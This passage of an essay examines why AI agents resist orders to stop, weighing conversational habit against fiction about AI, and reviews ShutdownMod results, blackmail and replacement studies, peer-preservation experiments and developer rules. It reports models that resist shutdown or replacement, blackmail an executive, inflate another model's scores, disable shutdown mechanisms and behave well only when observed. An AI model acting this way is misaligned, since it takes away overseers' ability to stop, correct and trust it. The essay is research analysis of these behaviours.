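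Biyani and colleagues conclude that models trade off two failures, obeying planted messages and ignoring genuine ones. Qwen and Fable seldom or never obeyed planted messages but often ignored genuine ones, while Gemini did the opposite. But when the genuine message used the same wording as the planted one, Fable obeyed it in 96% of tests, so it distinguished the two well in this case, though 32 planted messages are a small sample. Some resistance to stop messages may be a side effect of training agents to ignore instructions hidden in data, in which case the way people talk would explain little of it.

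### Differences between the six messages

All six messages told the agent to stop, but they gave different reasons and named different sources.

| Message | Distinctive wording | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | Developer conversations | SWE-bench, no signature | Terminal-Bench, no signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct stop | "Stop now, please" | 0.6% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 6.0% | 23.7% |
| Managerial | A human overseer requests an emergency halt | 0.6% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 3.1% |
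| Incident | "Production is down" | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 18.3% |
| Scheduled | "Shutdown signal issued" | 1.0% | 6.4% | 1.2% | 6.3% | 22.5% |
| Cancellation | The requesting team has cancelled the task | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 3.1% | 5.1% |
| Budget | The agent has used 95% of its token budget | 1.5% | 4.4% | 1.2% | 20.6% | 31.1% |

Conversation analysis suggests that a plain order leaves the least room for refusal. The direct stop is the plainest message here, but it had no consistent effect. Its failure rate was the highest in the developer conversations and one of the lowest on Terminal-Bench with a signature. Nearly all the failures in the conversations came from Qwen, and in 46% of the labelled failures the agent accepted the order in words but chose to postpone. Some of this apparent resistance may be a misunderstanding of what "postpone" meant.

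A habit learned from people's replies to each other should also be stronger when a person is asking. In all five comparisons, however, agents resisted the scheduled shutdown message, which came from software, more than the managerial message, which named a human overseer. Entitlement might explain this, since a human overseer claims more right to be obeyed than a scheduler. But an agent could also give more weight to a human overseer's order without having learned anything about turn-taking.

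The cancellation message had the lowest rate in all three settings with a signature. It said that nobody would use the agent's changes, so there was no longer any point in finishing. This supports the unfinished task as an explanation. The budget message often had the opposite effect, perhaps because it made time seem short. Kimi replied to one such message, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget."

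The agents' reasons for not complying also changed with the message. On Terminal-Bench, agents questioned whether the incident message was genuine in 71% of their non-compliant replies to it, and put the task first in 48% of those to the scheduled shutdown message. These patterns look more like judgments about each message's content than a general habit of objecting. The researchers warn against reading much into the ranking, because the messages differed in source, reason and tone all at once.

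If agents resist in order to finish, they might resist more as the end approaches. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recordings to 1.2% in the last, and more agents wrote that they were nearly done. On Terminal-Bench, non-compliance peaked at 4.5% near the middle and then fell to 1.9%. Qwen accounted for much of that fall, because it showed less suspicion of the messages later in its work. The developer conversations showed no clear trend.

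All six messages are orders or notices that end in orders. None accuses the agent of wrongdoing or threatens a consequence if it continues. The best-supported prediction of the argument from conversation is about accusations, since denial is the preferred response to them, but ShutdownMod does not test that prediction. Biyani and colleagues have released their code, so a researcher could add "You have been corrupting these files" to one version of a message and count denials separately from failures to stop.

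### What an agent says and what it does

A harmless objection and a dangerous one can have the same wording. In *Symbol/Referent Confusions in Language Model Alignment Experiments*, John Wentworth and David Lorell warned against confusing the two. They were responding to *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, a fictional debate in which one character offers a conversation with GPT-4 as an example of a corrigible AI. The assistant in that conversation promises not to resist shutdown, but nobody tries to shut it down.

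Wentworth and Lorell propose a better test for an agent that plans by writing notes to itself. A researcher would pause the agent, write "the user is trying to shut me down" where it normally receives observations, and let it continue. If the agent planned to allow the shutdown and then did so, that would be good evidence that this system is corrigible, but little evidence about other systems built on the same model. The test could also miss the problems that worry Wentworth and Lorell most, which don't show in visible behaviour.

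ShutdownMod comes close to this test because it puts the message into the agent's work and checks whether the agent issues further commands. But an agent that chooses "stop" in ShutdownMod has only declared that it will stop. The tests don't show whether a running agent would stay stopped, or whether it would have tried to prevent the operator from sending the message.

A critic of the essay objected that a model's promise is still evidence, since a model that says it would allow shutdown is more likely to do so than one that says it would not. How strong that evidence is depends on how often resistant models make the same promise. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of models would allow shutdown and that 95% of those say so. If 80% of the others say so too, the probability that a model making the promise would keep it is

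(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.80) = 0.91

The promise raised the probability only from 90% to 91%. If only 10% of the resistant models had made the promise, the probability would be 99%. Wentworth replied that researchers who ask people whether they have done something should report the answers and let readers decide how much to believe them.

An agent's promise may also not cover every process the agent has started. Another participant in the discussion imagined an agent with several helper processes, one of which manages computing power. The main process might accept a shutdown while the helper detected that machines were about to disappear and rented new ones. If this happened with the invoice agent, its "All right" would be false even though it was sincere.

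### Whether an AI may openly refuse

Researchers disagree about which open objections are acceptable, even when a model's actions match its words. One dispute began with a letter in which Claude 3 Opus objected to retraining and wrote that it would resist having its values overwritten. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, took the letter as a sign of a very incorrigible system that would prevent its own retraining if it could.

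An Anthropic researcher thought that a model behaves well when it refuses openly and badly when it pretends to cooperate, for example by slipping errors into the work or secretly copying itself. Developers can recover from an open refusal by finding someone else to do the job, but sabotage may leave them unable to understand or correct the problem. The researcher also considered the letter weak evidence of what the model would do if it had the chance to resist.

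Habryka answered that this distinction will be hard to maintain. A company can replace an employee who won't do a task, but AI systems may come to run most of the training process themselves. If developers retrain an AI by instructing it to retrain itself, a refusal has much the same effect as sabotage. Habryka would accept a system that stated its preference and then complied.

Fabien Roger, also of Anthropic, started closer to the researcher's position but became less comfortable with it during the exchange. Roger thought refusals were fine as long as people could easily change what the AI refuses to do. But people might need the AI's active help to make such changes, because they may no longer understand the training systems well enough to run them alone. A model could also pressure decision-makers honestly and legitimately by repeatedly telling them how strongly it objects to a change.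 Roger preferred to keep a second group of AI systems that almost never refuse, and to use other software to guard against misuse.

Roger's point about pressure also applies to an agent's honest requests for more time, whether they come from conversational habit or from a drive to finish.

Another participant suggested that models will tend to treat demands for obedience as coercion because the people they imitate would. This resembles the argument from conversation but concerns human attitudes to being controlled. If it is right, even a model that answers every order politely will tend to resent being controlled.

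The dispute is mainly about whether a model may refuse to help with retraining, which is different from refusing to stop. A model that declines to write training data is withholding work, whereas an invoice agent that declines to stop keeps working after it has been told not to. An argument for allowing the first kind of refusal therefore doesn't justify the second.

### The developers' rules

Anthropic makes a similar distinction in Claude's constitution. Claude may decline to take part in projects it finds morally abhorrent, as a conscientious objector would, but must be open about not helping. It may not resist correction or a pause by lying, sabotage or trying to copy itself elsewhere.

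Anthropic calls the constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude, but acknowledges that training may not always achieve that vision. It also expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, because Claude was trained on human text. This claim is much broader than the argument from conversation, and Anthropic presents the reliance on human concepts partly as an advantage.

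OpenAI gives more weight to instructions. Its March 2026 *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that models should follow a chain of command and not pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. A comment on *Claude's new constitution* reports that some people consider this safer than giving a model long-term goals, which could lead it to subvert human control for the greater good.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes a new section that requires models to actively support oversight, correction and shutdown. They should also make their actions easy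 to follow and report any disagreement with a decision.

Another new rule requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task looks like a simulation or a test. The rule is relevant to the earlier shutdown experiments, in which Gemini often suspected that the shutdown notice was part of a puzzle. Mowshowitz questions why the rule mentions only side effects. He also thinks many of the document's new examples are so easy that they won't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

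None of these people or companies has judged the invoice agent, but their positions suggest how they would assess its six possible replies.

| Reply | ShutdownMod's score | Actions alone | Habryka | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent stop | Undecided | Complies | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable, if the agent has no disagreement to report |
| "All right", and stops | Stop, if the agent also selects that action | Complies | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable, with the same condition |
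| Objecting but stopping | Stop, if the agent also selects that action | Complies | Acceptable | Acceptable | What the rules ask for when it disagrees |
| Asking to finish first | Non-compliant if it postpones | Depends on whether it pauses | Acceptable if it pauses and accepts the answer | Acceptable if honest and it pauses | Acceptable if it pauses |
| Open refusal, and carries on | Non-compliant | Resists | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
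| Covert subversion | May pass as a stop | Resists | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

The test and the rules differ most over asking to finish first. Postponements made up 54% of the failures in ShutdownMod's developer conversations, and without them the failure rate would fall from 1.4% to about 0.6%. The rules would allow some of these replies, if the agent waited for an answer before doing more work. But the software recorded a postponement whether or not the agent tried to keep working, so the published figures don't show how many agents waited.

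## Stories about AI as a rival explanation

In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 kills four of five astronauts after learning of a plan to disconnect it. As the fifth shuts it down, HAL admits to poor decisions, promises to do better and says it is afraid. Pretraining text includes many stories about machines like HAL, along with reviews, forum threads and research papers about them. A model might resist shutdown because AI characters in that text do, even if people in the same text stop when told to.

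Like the argument from conversation, this explanation traces the bias to the training text, but here the model copies a type of character instead of people's habits of reply. It is a special case of persona selection in which the character is an AI.

HAL's last speech shows how much the two explanations overlap. HAL gives reasons and offers an alternative, as people do when they decline a request, because the screenwriters wrote the machine's lines to sound like human speech. We therefore can't tell from the wording of a model's objection whether it came from stories about AI or from human conversation.

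### A person and an AI told to stop

A better test would give a pretrained model passages that differ only in who is told to stop. In one version, a clerk is converting the ten thousand invoices, and in the other, an AI agent is. Each is told to stop with either a request or a threat. These invented figures show the share of continuations in which the character resists:

| | Clerk, request | Clerk, threat | AI, request | AI, threat |
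|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only conversation matters | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Only stories about AI matter | 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Both matter | 20% | 60% | 60% | 85% |

The difference between the AI and the clerk measures the effect of text about AI. Comparing the threat with the request measures the effect of the conversational act, but less cleanly, because stories about AI also contain threats.

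The stakes would have to be the same for both characters, because a clerk who stops work can go home, while an AI agent may be switched off for good. The researcher could leave out any mention of shutdown, or tell both characters that a replacement starts tomorrow.

The explanations also lead to different predictions about small corrections. Few stories about AI involve a correction as small as a change of date format, so a model copying them should resist only shutdown, replacement and confinement. No published study appears to have made the full comparison, but several have varied either what models read about AI or whom a scenario threatens.

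### Changing what models read about AI

Tice and colleagues trained four versions of the same model, each on about 550 billion tokens. The first used ordinary web text, and the second used text with most discussion of AI removed. The third used ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AI systems, and the fourth used ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved ones. In both cases, the added documents made up about 1% of the total. The table shows how often each version, before any post-training, chose the misaligned action when given two options.

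| Training text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Other language models wrote the added documents as research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots. Each document showed an AI in a situation like the one in an article question and explained why it chose one action over the other. There were about 2,800 documents of each kind for every article question, so the drop from 45% to 9% might partly reflect learned answers to those particular questions. None of the documents were written for the textbook questions, but the rate fell just as steeply on them.

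The documents about bad behaviour had far less effect. They raised the rate by six points on the article questions, to about chance, and left it unchanged on the textbook questions. If models misbehave simply because they were trained on so much text about misbehaving machines, millions more examples should have raised the rate more. But ordinary text may already contain so many examples that adding more makes little difference.

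Removing text about AI lowered the rate, but the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion as well as stories about villains such as HAL. A shortage of good examples would explain these results at least as well as an excess of bad ones.

All four versions then went through the same post-training, with about two million example dialogues and 270,000 rated pairs of replies. When given a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI.

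The model trained on more text about badly behaved AI ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. However, some versions given these documents later in training stayed more misaligned after post-training.

Adding the good documents only in roughly the last tenth of training brought most of the benefit, with a tenth as much added text. The researchers also tried adding them after this training, in an extra billion tokens, half of them from good documents. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for one trained on good documents throughout. A small amount of late text can therefore outweigh much of a model's earlier training text, including decades of fiction.

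The results from Tice and colleagues are strong evidence that pretraining text can shift which action a model chooses for an AI, and that some of the shift survives post-training. Two premises of the argument from conversation are true only if something similar holds for replies to orders. But the study varied what the text said about AI and did not set out to vary how people answer one another. The added documents also describe deliberate choices, while the argument is about the next turn in a conversation.

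The researchers also trained each version only once. Post-training included no reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, so the study could not show whether rewards for finishing tasks would erase the effect or cause additional resistance.

### Chatbots and agents under threat

The best-known early case is the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. When a user asked about showings of a new film, the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022 and called him rude when he corrected it. It told Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its hidden instructions, that it would probably choose its own survival over his. After the journalist Kevin Roose asked about its "shadow self", it wrote that it wanted to be free of its rules. Microsoft said that long conversations could confuse the model and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.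 The company limited the length of conversations.

The quarrel about the date looks like an argument on a forum, and the wish for freedom looks like science fiction. These conversations can only illustrate the two explanations, because people shared them for their strangeness and nobody ran matched versions without the correction or the threat.

Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic ran a more systematic study in 2025. They gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. In the main scenario, the model learned an embarrassing secret about an executive who was about to shut it down. According to *Agentic Misalignment in Sub-Frontier Models*, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the secret to blackmail him in 80% to 96% of runs.

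Lynch and colleagues found that either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's goal and the company's could be enough to produce misconduct. When they removed both, the misconduct disappeared or nearly did. *Agentic Misalignment in Sub-Frontier Models* reports a rerun with seven smaller models, in which blackmail occurred only when both were present. Gemma 3 12B blackmailed the executive in 28% of runs, the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did so in 3%, and three models never did. These models were presumably all trained on a good deal of fiction about AI, so such stories can't by themselves explain the differences between them.

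Anthropic now favours an explanation based on stories about AI. The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic researchers as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Kutasov and colleagues add that Claude treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaves like an AI in such a story.

They tested this partly by changing the AI's name. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. So the character the model is playing affects its behavior. But every character was an AI, so the test doesn't show how a human character would have behaved.

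Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail in their experiments by training models on stories of well-behaved AI that were not about blackmail. About 12,000 of the stories showed psychological skills such as setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding these to the other training documents cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many were about ordinary but difficult conversations with users, so they taught models both what an AI is like and how to respond to pressure. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories mattered.

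Another of their results suggests that a model can learn the lesson without stories about an AI in trouble. They trained a model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. This reduced misconduct as much as training on a set of examples 28 times larger in which the AI faced the dilemma itself. The model applied what it learned from advising people to its own conduct, although the adviser in the conversations was still an AI.

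None of this proves that bad stories caused the original misconduct. Good stories could reduce it whatever the cause.

### How much the threat matters

Järviniemi and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, point out a problem with comparing scenarios with and without a threat. Suppose researchers start with a threat scenario, see no misconduct, and rewrite it until some appears. If they then remove the threat, the rate of misconduct will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because they tuned every other detail to produce misconduct with the threat present. Lynch and colleagues had revised their scenarios to bring out misconduct, so their comparison is open to this objection.

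To reduce the problem, *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) tuned its scenarios on random combinations of twelve factors, one of which was a threat to the AI. The study collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 settings. In one setting, an assistant that chose which messages a chief executive should see could hide a recommendation to discontinue the assistant. The study estimated how much each factor multiplied the odds of misconduct.

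The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, making that goal conflict with what people wanted, telling the model not to act in ways people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. The threat was not among these four. Under both text-based explanations, a threat should matter a lot, because threats drive stories about AI and are also supposed to provoke objections in conversation. However, most of the misconduct was fairly mild, and a threat might matter more in scenarios about shutdown itself.

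A Google DeepMind study from March 2026 also points towards goals as an explanation. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the researchers traced earlier results largely to prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. Without that wording, scheming to avoid shutdown fell to almost nothing. The wording could have led the model to imitate the goal-obsessed machines familiar from fiction, or it could simply have instructed the model to put its goal first.

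In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini and colleagues varied the model's role instead. They told a model that it was the system in use and that a candidate replacement scored higher on standard tests, then asked whether to switch. They also gave it the same scores but told it that it was the candidate. If the model recommended against switching as the system in use but for switching as the candidate, they counted a reversal in its own favour.

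Thirteen of the 23 models reversed their answers in more than 40% of 1,000 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 3.5% and a version of Grok 4 Fast in 77.7%. The researchers also asked the models to judge as outsiders. These judgments agreed more with the answers the models gave as the candidate than with those they gave as the system in use, so most of the bias came from resisting replacement.

They then added a sentence to the instructions of two versions of Qwen3-30B:

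| Added sentence | Reversals, without extended reasoning | Reversals, with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will answer too, and we will compare | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| You should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

Calling the new model a version of the old one reduced resistance, and mentioning a competitor increased it slightly. The figures for extended reasoning are less certain because the 33.2% result varied widely between runs.

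Models defending their place often invented switching costs, then dismissed the same costs when they were the proposed replacement. This looks like the human habit of giving a reason when declining. But a fictional computer would also argue for its survival, and an employee would argue for a job. The outsider had nothing to lose, so the experiment lacks the most useful comparison, a human employee facing a better-qualified replacement.

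### Protecting another model

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would protect another AI model. They asked a model to assess another model's work or to manage the server that held the other model's files. Doing either job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The researchers did not tell the first model to prevent this, and only gave it information about how the two had worked together before.

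All eight models tested sometimes protected another model, for example by inflating its scores or disabling its shutdown. They did so more often when the two had cooperated well, at rates of up to 99%. They also protected themselves more when another model was present. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials with another model present and 1% without.

Claude Haiku 4.5 objected openly. It refused tasks that would lead to the other model's shutdown, called them unethical, said the model deserved an appeal, and sometimes tried to change the user's mind. The argument from conversation predicts that models will give reasons and propose another procedure, as Haiku did, but most of the models acted covertly. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn she did not know why Haiku was different.

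In *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026), the researchers mention several possible explanations: human patterns of protecting others, a general reluctance to harm other agents, and something like solidarity between AI systems. Kahn adds role play and safety training that models apply too broadly.

A replication called *Peer preservation in LLMs* tested one of these ideas by replacing the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, while keeping everything else the same. Across the four models tested, the rate of misconduct did not differ significantly between the two versions. With 50 runs per version, a single comparison could miss a difference of nearly 20 points, so the true rates may differ.

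This counts against solidarity between AI systems as an explanation. It also fits poorly with a purely story-based explanation, since stories about machines that resist their own shutdown give a model little reason to save a person's job. A habit of protecting colleagues, learned from human text or from safety training, would explain both versions. But the replication changed who needed protection, while the character resisting instructions was always an AI. A test of the argument from conversation would have to change that character.

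The replication also followed one small model, OLMo-3-7B, through post-training. Total misconduct across four types barely changed (16.3%, 17.5% and 15.1% at successive stages). Unauthorised copying of the other model's files became less common, but behaving well only when observed became more common. Measuring only the copying would have made post-training look effective.

### Tests that read like stories

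Critics object that many of these scenarios read like fiction. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the blogger nostalgebraist, who called Anthropic's approach "deeply, offensively unserious work". The playwright Anton Chekhov advised writers to remove any gun that nobody is going to fire, so readers expect a gun in a story to be fired, and the executive's secret in the email scenario creates the same expectation. A reader who comes across a secret, a deadline and a threatened machine within a few pages expects the machine to use the secret.

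heise online's *AI models do not want to be switched off* retells a simple example of the same effect from the psychologist Gary Marcus. He listed the harmless ingredients of a drink and asked ChatGPT what would happen if he drank it, in the style of a crime novel. ChatGPT answered that he would be dead. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) reports that reading negative stories also made models choose worse in later moral dilemmas, and that the changes followed a pattern and did not look like random errors.

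Even the imaginary company in the peer-protection study, OpenBrain, shares its name with the leading AI company in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems deceive their developers. A model trained on *AI 2027* could have associated the name with that scenario.

Another result seems to count against the objection. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. If it misbehaved because it knew the scene was invented, it should have done so more often when it wrote that it was being tested. But stories about AI could also explain the difference, because a character in a thriller believes that the events are real, while an AI that says it is being tested belongs to a different kind of story, in which it usually behaves well.

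*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends the tests by arguing that a model simulates a character, so an artificial scene still shows what the assistant character would do in it. This is a good reason to take the results seriously, since a real company could also face a dramatic situation. But the argument doesn't establish how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary work. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misconduct in the first versions of their scenarios.

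LawAI rejects the literary explanation and argues that the threat, and the incentive it creates for an agent with goals, best explain the behaviour. Before one blackmail attempt, GPT-4.5 wrote of the "imminent threat of termination to my existence" and weighed the risks of acting. This reasoning fits self-preservation, but a novelist would give a threatened computer much the same thoughts, so the reasoning can't show which explanation is right.

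If a test reads like a thriller, a model that continues the story could resist as fictional machines do when they fight their creators, or as people do when they defy orders and answer threats with threats. The objection that a test reads like a plot therefore does not favour conversation over stories about AI. Rewriting the email scenario with a human assistant who faces dismissal and knows the same secret would help separate the two explanations. If the human character turned to blackmail as often as the AI, stories about machines would not be needed to explain it, although the plot might still be responsible. Repeating both versions as a dull office record, without the secret or the deadline, would show how much the behaviour depended on the plot.

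A training experiment could separate the two sources more directly. A researcher could continue training copies of one of Tice and colleagues' models, each on one of three sets of documents of equal length. The first set would show AI systems accepting orders to stop, the second would show people accepting the same orders without mentioning AI, and the third, a control, would show people at work with nobody giving orders. A full training run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a specialised AI chip, but an extra billion tokens should take less than 1% of that.

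The researcher would then tell each copy, acting as an AI agent, to stop, and would compare how often the copies resisted. If only the documents about AI lowered the rate relative to the control, that would count against the argument from conversation. If the documents about people lowered it about as much as the documents about AI, then how people answer orders in text would also affect how AI agents respond to them.
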